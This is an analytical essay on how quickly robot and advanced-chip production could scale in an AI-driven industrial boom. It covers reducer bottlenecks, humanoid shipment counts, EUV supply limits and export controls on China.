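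An industry that had not been growing would double every 11 months to two years under a shock of this size. This is close to Binder's range for a fully automated economy, and the wartime managers achieved it with human workers. But they did it by taking steel, workers and factories from the rest of the economy. American car makers, for example, stopped producing civilian cars in 1942 and made planes and tanks instead. A country can do this for a few products at a time, but an industrial explosion needs nearly all of heavy industry to grow, and industries can't all expand by taking resources from each other.

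The United States also entered the war with many unemployed workers and idle factories after the Depression. On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks, and companies would put their own money into making them. The growth in shell production, at a rate that doubles output every 16 months, may be the best guide to what Western governments can do when they badly want something but haven't taken control of industry.

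Early growth in a mobilization can be a poor guide to later growth. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought that American production of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in the first year or two, and suggested that robot output could grow tenfold a year for five years, from 10,000 to a billion. That would be a 100,000-fold increase. At the growth rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest case in the table, output would increase about 2,200-fold in five years.

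Of these cases, rubber most resembles a foreign chokepoint. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. The US government paid for a new synthetic rubber industry and made it a top priority, but building it still took four years. In the meantime, the country relied on stocks, recycling and rationing. The United States already knew how to make synthetic rubber in small amounts, so a country that lost an input it had never made would probably need longer, unless AI could speed up the work considerably.

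### The robot factories in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes that a company with superhuman AI could quickly convert car plants to make robots. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company starts buying a tenth of the country's car plants in February 2028. By the middle of the year, robot production is on course to reach a million a month.

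Judging by past conversions, American car plants can't be converted as quickly as the scenario assumes. It allows four or five months, while Denain and Rivière estimate six to ten. American plants make about a million cars a month, and the scenario expects a tenth of that capacity to produce 100,000 robots a month. It doesn't explain where the other 900,000 in its monthly total of a million robots would come from. That total includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoid robots, and some of these might come from factories that need little conversion.

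In the other ending of *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028, about six months after the build-up begins. The factories are in special economic zones in America and China, where governments have waived the usual rules. This is easier to believe because it includes Chinese factories. But Tesla's battery plant in the Lin-gang Special Area, a real zone of this kind, took nine months to build, even with simplified approvals and some of the world's fastest builders.

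*AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that the conversion is faster than any in history. It argues that superintelligent AI could keep track of every supplier and tell every worker, over a phone, exactly which part to install. As evidence that good management can save a lot of time, it mentions a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. It rightly treats this claim with great caution, because Musk's company skipped much of the construction by using an existing factory building, and the case is famous because it was so fast.

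However, slower conversion would not change the scenario much. If each plant took ten months to convert instead of four or five, the first robots would arrive about half a year later, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty about when superhuman AI will exist. Finding the parts for a million robots a month could be a much bigger problem.

### What AI could speed up

AI would be most useful at the start of a project. It could design a plant and write the permit applications in days, and governments could use it to check the applications. But if the law requires a period for public objections, only a government can decide to shorten it. Even without any design or permit work, an American chip plant would take about 30 months on the figures above, much longer than the whole project takes in Taiwan.

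*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer in the industry, suggests that AGI could plan and design a chip plant ten times as fast and do engineering work 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But speeding up these tasks can save at most the time they add to the schedule. If planning and engineering account for ten months of a 38-month project, doing them ten times as fast saves nine months, and doing them a thousand times as fast saves only about one more. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that using AI to schedule construction brings production forward by two months.

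AI could save more time by making up for lack of experience. An inexperienced American crew with good instructions at every step might build almost as fast as a Taiwanese one. AI could also help by training more technicians, as the engineer's essay predicts. Later, robots could work day and night and assemble buildings from ready-made sections.

Some construction steps take a minimum amount of time, however good the planning. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction and usually needs about four weeks to reach its full design strength. Builders can put weight on it sooner, or use sections that hardened elsewhere, so this delays them by weeks at most. Workers have to heat the brick lining of a new furnace slowly, since otherwise trapped water would turn to steam and crack it. Neither step explains why a factory takes two years to build, and physics doesn't seem to prevent robots from finishing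 an ordinary factory in a few months.

Improving chip yields is a more serious obstacle. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to go through a plant because it needs hundreds of steps, one after another. Engineers who change an early step may have to wait most of that time to see how the finished chips turn out, so they can get only about four complete rounds of results a year, each building on the last. AI could test many changes at once, learn more from each round, and catch some faults with measurements along the way, but it couldn't make the chips finish much sooner without changing the process itself.

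Binder assumes that AGI could cut both the time to make a batch and the time to get a new plant running properly to about a third of what they are now. An American chip plant now takes 38 months to start production and another one to two years to reach full output, or four to five years in total. If AI cut construction to Taiwan's 20 months and the second stage to a third, the plant would reach full output in roughly 24 to 28 months. The one-third figure is Binder's judgement and has little evidence behind it. Even in this optimistic case, a country without advanced chip plants would be about two years away from having one, provided it could get the machines.

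### Waiting in a queue

The time it takes to get a machine depends on how long the manufacturer needs to make it and how many other customers are ahead in the queue. Binder's growth model includes only the manufacturing time. That makes sense for estimating the world's long-run growth rate, but it leaves out the wait faced by a country that is at the back of the queue when the takeoff starts.

Suppose a company makes 100 machines a year, needs three months to make each one, and already has orders for 300. A new customer will wait more than three years. If the company immediately starts building a second factory to double its capacity, and construction takes 18 months, it will have delivered 150 machines by the time the factory opens and can make the other 150 in the next nine months. The customer still waits more than two years, almost all of it in the queue. Better management can't shorten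 the wait much unless it increases the existing factory's output.

Waiting times for machines can also differ between countries, because a government can order manufacturers on its territory to serve domestic customers first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the government put orders it considers important for national defence ahead of others. If a company makes 100 machines a year, a foreign customer behind 300 other orders would normally wait three years. If new domestic orders took half of the company's output, that customer would wait six years. The supplier's government wouldn't have to ban exports, and its own factories would get their machines within months.

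## Robots and the parts they are made from

A robot maker that wanted to expand quickly would have to wait for several kinds of parts, and the longest wait would probably be for gears. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 motorized joints, not counting its fingers, and most of these joints need a small precision gearbox that few companies can make well.

### Inside a humanoid

Each joint contains an actuator, which combines a motor, a gearbox or screw, a sensor that measures the joint's position (an encoder) and control electronics. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force. A precision reducer is a compact gearbox that reduces the speed and increases the force, so a motor small enough to fit in a hip can lift a leg. Where the robot needs a straight push, a screw converts the motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

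McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Sensors make up another 10 to 20 percent, computers and controls 10 to 15 percent, and the frame and battery 5 to 10 percent each. The parts cost $30,000 to $150,000 in total, and the industry hopes to get this below $20,000.

The table lists some of the main suppliers. It combines information from McKinsey, *Embodied AI* by MERICS (a German think tank that studies China), and *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* by SemiAnalysis (a technology research firm).

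| Part | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Reducers | Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) |
| Precision screws | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), SKF (Sweden) |
| Servo motors, which correct their own position | Yaskawa and Panasonic (Japan), Bosch and Siemens (Germany), KUKA (Germany, Chinese-owned), Rockwell (US) |
| Magnets for the motors | JL MAG and other Chinese firms |
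| Force sensors | ATI (US), OnRobot (Denmark) |
| Laser distance sensors (lidar) | Hesai (China) |
| Grippers | Schunk and Festo (Germany), Destaco (US) |
| Main computer | Nvidia (US) |
| Battery cells | CATL (China), LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |

Suppliers already make motors, cameras and batteries in huge numbers for electric cars and consumer electronics. Reducers, roller screws and force sensors have much smaller markets, and McKinsey expects shortages of them. Robot makers can't yet commit to large orders for years ahead, so suppliers have little reason to build big factories, and the parts stay expensive.

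### Which part would run out first

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, of four-legged robots every ten months, and of arms every eight years. If the trend for humanoids continued, factories would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in this projection, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

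Dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs gives the number of robots that existing parts factories could supply each year if nobody else bought the parts. Reducers, which come in three main types, have the lowest results, so they would run out first.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
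| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid needs all three types, so at most about 500,000 could be made a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. The supply of force sensors and high-resolution encoders would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would allow far more.

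Redesigning the joints wouldn't raise the limit much. Even if any reducer could go in any joint, the world's 17 million reducers would be enough for only about 770,000 robots at 22 per robot. The practical limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. A typical industrial arm has six joints, each with a reducer, so 570,000 arms would need about 3.4 million. If half of these are cycloidal, as they often are in heavy arms, industrial robots already use most of the cycloidal reducers the world makes. Humanoid makers would have to outbid industrial robot makers or wait for new factories.

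More dexterous hands would reduce the number of robots that existing reducer output could supply. The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands, and Denain and Rivière think highly dexterous ones could at least triple the number of reducers it needs. They say Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, but McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together, which fits better with a tripling. If each of those 50 actuators needed its own strain-wave reducer, a robot would need 62 strain-wave reducers, and existing output would be enough for only about 190,000 robots a year. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, so existing factories might struggle to make them.

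Warehouses and many light factories could use robots with simpler hands, and better software can make up for some of the lost dexterity. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. But an industrial explosion requires robots that can do nearly every manual job, including wiring buildings and repairing machines in cramped spaces, and some of those jobs would be very hard without good hands.

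### Robot output after a jump in demand

Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them soars. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth by the end of 2030. The table gives the yearly production rate the world could reach by then.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the upper limit |
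|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |

The estimate for humanoids depends mostly on reducers. Under suppliers' existing plans, reducer output would at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that a jump in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. For a 30-fold increase over the five years from 2025, human workers would have to double output almost every year. They argue that this is possible because reducers need micrometre precision, compared with nanometres for chips, and their factories don't need clean rooms.

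McKinsey is less optimistic because makers of strain-wave reducers need specialized tools and measuring equipment, and customers test the parts for a long time before approving them. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up, although they are among the first parts to run out in Denain and Rivière's calculation. The two analyses are compatible, since a part can be scarce today even if its production is easy to expand. Denain and Rivière's ranking is probably the better guide to the first year of a boom, and McKinsey's to later years.

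Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole build-up. They leave out superintelligent AI and robots that help make more robots, so their ranges may be too low for a takeoff. Robots couldn't help much at first, though, because there would be so few.

If each humanoid robot replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, an annual output of ten million would do the work of 40 million people. That is about 1 percent of the world's workforce but nearly a quarter of the American workforce, so these robots could make a big difference to a single country that got most of them.

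### How many humanoids China shipped in 2026

The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body, counted more than 40,000 humanoids shipped from China in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Market research firms count far fewer. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts about 9,700 from the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) gives AgiBot's share of Counterpoint's count as 43.1 percent, which implies about 22,500 humanoids worldwide.

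Of three other counts, some are higher than this one and some are lower. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a count by the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports one by the research firm IDC. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the third, by another Chinese industry group, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance.

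| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from China | Not given | Not given |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | Not given | Not given |

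*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the committee didn't disclose how it counted, so nobody outside the committee can fully explain its figure. Mixing up robots built, shipped and sold would explain only a little of the gap. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215, so its highest figure was only 10 percent above its lowest.

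By the highest counts, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 17,000 humanoids, so other Chinese companies would have had to ship at least 23,000 to reach the committee's total. Counterpoint's figures imply that all makers worldwide other than AgiBot and Unitree shipped about a quarter of that. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and the research firms may have missed some of the smaller ones. The committee may also have included simpler machines that the research firms don't count as humanoids. The research firms' totals are reasonably close, so a figure between 19,000 and 25,000 seems more likely.

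The dispute doesn't affect the main conclusions. In every count that gives a share, Chinese companies make at least 95 percent of the world's humanoids, and production is still well below the limit set by reducer supply. Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is about 64,000 a year, an eighth of what existing reducer factories could support if humanoid makers bought their entire output. American companies make very few. Fortune (2026) reports that Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025.

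### What the robots do

Most of these robots don't replace workers. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. About 19 percent went to shops and other places where they serve or guide visitors, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 humanoids.

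In sharp contrast, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) attributes more than 70 percent of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. "Commercial" may include any business that buys a robot, even one that rents it out for shows. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, amusement parks and public transport, and Infox.ru reports that industrial use was still mostly experimental.

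Trials in Chinese factories have covered a narrow range of tasks. MERICS describes humanoids from the company UBTech that inspect products, sort materials and assemble simple components in electric car plants. Humanoids from another company, Kepler, carry loads of up to 30 kilograms. They still struggle to fit cables or insert small parts. UBTech's founder said that humanoids in Chinese factories were "only half as efficient as humans". Even that may overstate their efficiency, because companies choose trial tasks that they expect robots to manage.

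Videos can make humanoid robots look more capable than they are, because many follow a programmed routine or have a person controlling them remotely. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, note that some robots are physically able to do a task but lack the software to do it alone. They also think factories may find simpler, cheaper machines good enough.

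Price is another obstacle. A typical industrial humanoid in China costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to MERICS. The Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would have to cost 160,000 yuan, or about $24,000, to pay for itself in two years. A robot half as productive as this worker would have to cost only 80,000 yuan if it worked the same hours, but could cost 240,000 yuan if it worked three shifts a day, because it would then do the work of one and a half people. Reliability may therefore matter as much as speed, since a robot that often breaks down can't work three shifts a day.

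If software is the main limit on what robots can do, AGI could make existing robots much more useful without any change to their bodies. A country that had spent years making robots for stage shows and classrooms would then already have the factories, suppliers and experienced workers to make robots for industry. This is the best reason to take today's shipments seriously, even though the robots do little useful work.

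Most industrial robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. China installed 295,000 of them in 2024, more than all other countries combined, and Chinese companies supplied 57 percent. A decade earlier, imports met nearly three-quarters of Chinese demand. Chinese companies are weakest in the car industry, which has the longest history of automation. They supply only 31 percent of the robots used there, compared with 80 percent in food and drink.

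China still has fewer robots per worker than some smaller countries. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give figures of 166 per 10,000 workers in China, 818 in Singapore and 1,220 in South Korea. They also warn that Chinese firms may exaggerate their robot purchases to get subsidies. MERICS puts China's yearly output of industrial robots at 556,000, nearly as many as the robot arms that Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole world, so its figure probably includes a wider range of machines.

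### Japanese and German parts

Chinese robot makers still buy many of their most precise parts from abroad. Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90 percent of the special ball screws robots use for precise positioning. Schaeffler and NSK are also among the largest makers of precision bearings. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that Nabtesco supplied nearly 60 percent of the world's gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots. Japan's FANUC and Yaskawa make their own motors and controllers, and FANUC and the Swiss-Swedish company ABB lead the market for high-end industrial robots. A Chinese ranking cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for key robot parts, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

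These companies have decades of practice. Nabtesco made its first cycloidal gear in 1980 and adapts most of its gearboxes to each customer's robot. A slightly inaccurate gear makes every movement of the arm less precise, and a robot that repeats a task thousands of times a day can tolerate little error.

Leaderdrive shows how a Chinese supplier can catch up. It set out in 2003 to make strain-wave reducers like Harmonic Drive's. SemiAnalysis reports that within 14 years it had made more than 100,000 and captured 90 percent of the Chinese market. That share seems too high if it includes imported reducers, but Leaderdrive is now a serious competitor. Fourteen years would be a very long time in a takeoff, but Leaderdrive had few customers at first, and a new supplier with guaranteed orders and AI engineers could probably move faster.

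According to MERICS, China also has 63 percent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. This figure measures the number of companies, not their output or quality, so it doesn't mean that China could do without foreign suppliers. If Japan and Germany stopped selling to China, its robot makers could use domestic screws and gears in many machines, though some would be less accurate or wear out sooner. High-end industrial robots would be affected most. An embargo would hurt China's robot makers, but it probably wouldn't stop them from making robots.

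Japan and Germany might also be unwilling to impose one. Their suppliers want Chinese customers, and some are helping to develop Chinese robots. For example, Bosch's investment arm has formed a joint venture with the Chinese humanoid maker Galbot. McKinsey describes another large car-parts supplier that signed three deals for humanoid actuators in five months, including one with China's Leju Robotics.

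### Building robots without Chinese parts

An American or European company could buy most types of robot parts outside China. Japan and Germany could supply the gears, screws and motors, South Korea the batteries, and the United States the computers and force sensors. Chinese magnets would be the hardest to replace, because China makes about 90 percent of the strong magnets that robot motors need. A company might also depend on China without knowing it. SemiAnalysis warns that parts labelled "Made in USA" can contain Chinese components and materials that passed through other countries.

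*Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the parts for a humanoid robot cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000, or about 2.8 times as much, without them. SemiAnalysis found that an ordinary robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, even if the US-built arm uses some Chinese parts.

Morgan Stanley's figures must refer to a fairly advanced robot. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Unitree sells its humanoids for about $25,000 on average, with a gross margin of roughly 60 percent, so each one costs only about $10,000 to make. Many of them are small robots used for research or entertainment, so they aren't a good guide to the cost of a machine that could replace a factory worker.

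Once robots could do any manual job, an extra $84,000 for parts would matter much less. If a robot's work were worth $240,000 a year, which is Davidson and Hadshar's figure, it would cover $130,000 of parts in less than seven months. In Binder's fast-growing economy, paying 2.8 times as much for robots would use about another 2.5 percent of output, so growth would slow only slightly.

The high cost does more harm before robots become that useful. Few customers will buy a robot that is slower than a person when its parts alone cost $130,000, so Western companies have trouble selling enough robots to justify large factories. If capable software arrived suddenly, Western companies would have to build those factories and train suppliers while Chinese companies were already expanding.

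Makers of humanoid robots would probably find it harder to get enough magnets, assembly lines and experienced engineers than enough gears. If Nabtesco makes 60 percent of the world's 2 million cycloidal reducers, its output would be enough for about 300,000 humanoids a year, hundreds of times what American companies make now. Makers of industrial arms would have to give up their supply, but a government could pay them to wait.

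Chinese companies similarly depend on American computers. MERICS lists Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech and Galbot among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, the Jetson Thor, and notes that Unitree also trains its robots in Nvidia's simulation software. However, SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that Unitree's G1 humanoid no longer contained any American components. American export controls have so far concentrated on the more powerful chips used in data centres.

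## Advanced chips and the machines that make them

In Binder's model, data centres control the robots and also run the AI that does office work and research. The chips in those data centres are much harder to make than the ones inside robots, and no country can make them alone.

### From design to server

Chip designers, such as those at Nvidia in California, use specialized software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. A chip plant then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The plant coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects part of the pattern onto it. Other machines remove or add material to match the pattern. After repeating this for dozens of layers, the plant cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

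The dies that do the calculations need a constant supply of data, so a packaging plant mounts them on a base with very fine wiring, millimetres from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another company then installs the finished chips in servers.

| Step | Main countries | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, Google, AMD |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence |
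| Wafers | Japan | Shin-Etsu, Sumco |
| Photoresist | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German optics | ASML, Zeiss |
| Other chipmaking tools | United States, Japan | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Making the logic dies | Taiwan | TSMC |
| HBM | South Korea (about 85%), United States (15%) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, ASE |
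| Server assembly | Taiwanese companies, with plants in several countries | Foxconn, Quanta |

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the source of the HBM shares, finds that the United States and its allies together have a monopoly on design software, the most advanced tools, and materials such as photoresist. But the United States would lose most of its supply of AI chips if Taiwan or South Korea stopped exporting, and its chip plants couldn't expand for long without Dutch machines.

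### How many EUV machines ASML can make

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that number by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110.

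Three months later, ASML said supply wouldn't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026). An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) expected TSMC to want about 45 machines in 2027 and get 38.

The main limit is the optics. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and only Zeiss makes mirrors that are accurate enough. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that only two sites, both in Germany, can build the optical systems. Zeiss began expanding one of them in 2022 and moved into the first new building in July 2026. The mirrors for ASML's newest model, which prints finer patterns, take months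 to machine. ASML is cutting its build time per machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, but that helps only if the optics arrive in time.

Lack of money doesn't explain the delay. By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion and paid another €1.2 billion in advance for optics. Zeiss may instead have had little reason to hurry, because EUV sales dipped in 2024.

ASML had shipped roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, so 65 more would increase the world's stock by about a fifth. An economy growing at Binder's rate of 0.59 would need 80 percent more of everything each year. Chip plants can partly make up the difference by upgrading their existing machines with parts that ASML sells.

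### Shortages of memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked ordinary memory (DRAM) dies, so a wafer used for HBM can't be used for phone and computer memory. The three big suppliers have shifted capacity to HBM, and DRAM has been scarce since 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone takes about half of the world's HBM. Even so, Nvidia had reportedly planned to give a flagship chip 1,000 gigabytes of memory and is now considering as little as 192.

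The shortage has been very profitable for CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times what it had been a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT's share of the world's DRAM capacity has grown only from 10 percent to just over 16 percent since 2024, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices rather than more memory sold.

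Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in advanced chip production in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't need EUV machines, so companies can expand it more easily than chip plants. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages can hold more dies and memory, but a single fault can also waste more of them.

### Would chips hold back an industrial explosion?

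In the discussion under Part 1 of his series, Binder gave two reasons to doubt it: chips are a small share of the capital that an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and an industry with long lead times can compensate by starting more plants. Another argument there was that EUV might be hard to scale up, but older kinds of chips would be much easier and are good enough for many machines.

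One reader replied that it all depends on whether a huge increase in spending can quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times. The reader suggested that chips might not limit the first doubling of the economy but could limit the fourth, and still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

Binder's argument works for an economy that has been growing fast for a while, but his critic's works for the first few years. If new mirror capacity takes four years to build and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, the economy will be exp(0.59 × 4), or about 11, times larger when the capacity is ready. To keep pace, Zeiss would have to start building ten times its present capacity now. ASML spent €4.4 billion at Zeiss in 2025, so a booming economy could easily afford this. But for the first four years, the only new capacity would be whatever Zeiss had started before the boom.

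How much this delay matters depends on how many chips automation needs. Binder's central estimate is that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations per second (1 petaflop per second). A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 petaflops per second. Binder puts a server's capacity at 30 petaflops per second, which gives his figure of 130 workers per server.

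That is probably about double the correct figure. His server contains eight Nvidia H100 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 2 petaflops each, or 16 in total. The higher figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. At 16 petaflops, a server replaces about 70 workers, or fewer if it runs below its maximum speed.

The next table uses this lower figure, with Binder's costs of $425,000 per server and $70,000 a year per worker. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's 2026 output equals 23 million H100s.

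| Computing needed per worker | Workers per server | Time for a server to pay for itself | Workers that Nvidia's 2026 chips could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 70 | 1 month | 200 million |
| 10 times as much | 7 | 10 months | 20 million |
| 100 times as much | 0.7 | 9 years | 2 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.07 | 87 years | 200,000 |

At the central estimate of the computing power needed to replace a worker, one year of Nvidia's output could replace more workers than the United States has. If it took ten times as much, companies would still want every chip they could get, but there wouldn't be enough for several years. If it took 100 times as much, a server would probably wear out before it paid for itself. Binder accepts that a requirement 1,000 times greater could slow growth a lot, though he expects the cost of running AI to fall quickly.

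The brain's computing power could plausibly be as much as about 100 times the central estimate, and AI systems could need much more or less computing than a brain. Simple jobs probably need less computing than engineering does. But companies won't use all their chips to replace workers, because they also need chips for AI research.

Computing power can grow much faster than the number of EUV machines. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output, measured in H100s, to grow about fourfold from 2026 to 2028, while ASML's plans would increase the stock of EUV machines by only about half. Better chip designs account for much of the difference, and chip plants can also switch capacity from phone chips to AI chips. This is good evidence for Binder's side, especially since his model assumes no technical progress. However, this growth in computing power doesn't help a country that can't buy the chips.

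### How far export controls have slowed China

China has never been able to buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them there. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and of HBM since the end of 2024. Japan and the Netherlands have added their own restrictions on tools.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore uses an older kind of lithography, deep ultraviolet (DUV). DUV machines can't print the finest patterns in one pass, so SMIC splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until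 after 2030.

Defects make the problem worse for large AI chips. If a wafer has D defects per unit of area, scattered at random, the share of dies of area A with no defects is

yield = exp(−DA)

Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, the yield for an 800-square-millimetre die would be only 12 percent. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its Ascend 950 uses dies of about 400. By the same calculation, the smaller die size would roughly double the yield, from 18 to 35 percent. These yields are calculated rather than measured, but they show why Huawei might prefer smaller dies.

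Even with low yields, SMIC can probably make more AI dies than China has memory for. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese plants could make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 in a pessimistic case, and for more than 6 million if half the dies worked and AI chips got half of the suitable capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei. SMIC's capacity is more of a concern for other Chinese designers. TrendForce reports that Cambricon hoped to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that the company has to compete with other important customers for capacity at SMIC.

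Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 shows how much it still depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Each Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, although its software is less mature.

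Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei hadn't said who made the HBM it was shipping. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 760,000 H100s.

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei could make more chips by using slower memory, as it does now, but those chips would be less useful for running large models.

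Export controls explain much of this gap, though China would probably trail in chipmaking even without them. Most directly, they bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. They have also created customers for China's own toolmakers. Rhodium Group finds that the top five Chinese toolmakers have increased their sales by 36 percent a year since mid-2024, while the top five foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by 3 percent a year.

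Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of China's chipmaking tools, and in April 2026 ASML expected 20 percent of its sales that year to go there, according to SemiWiki. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to stop supplying spare parts and repairs for restricted tools in China. If they did, existing plants there would gradually lose capacity, but China could retaliate by restricting the metals that toolmakers need.

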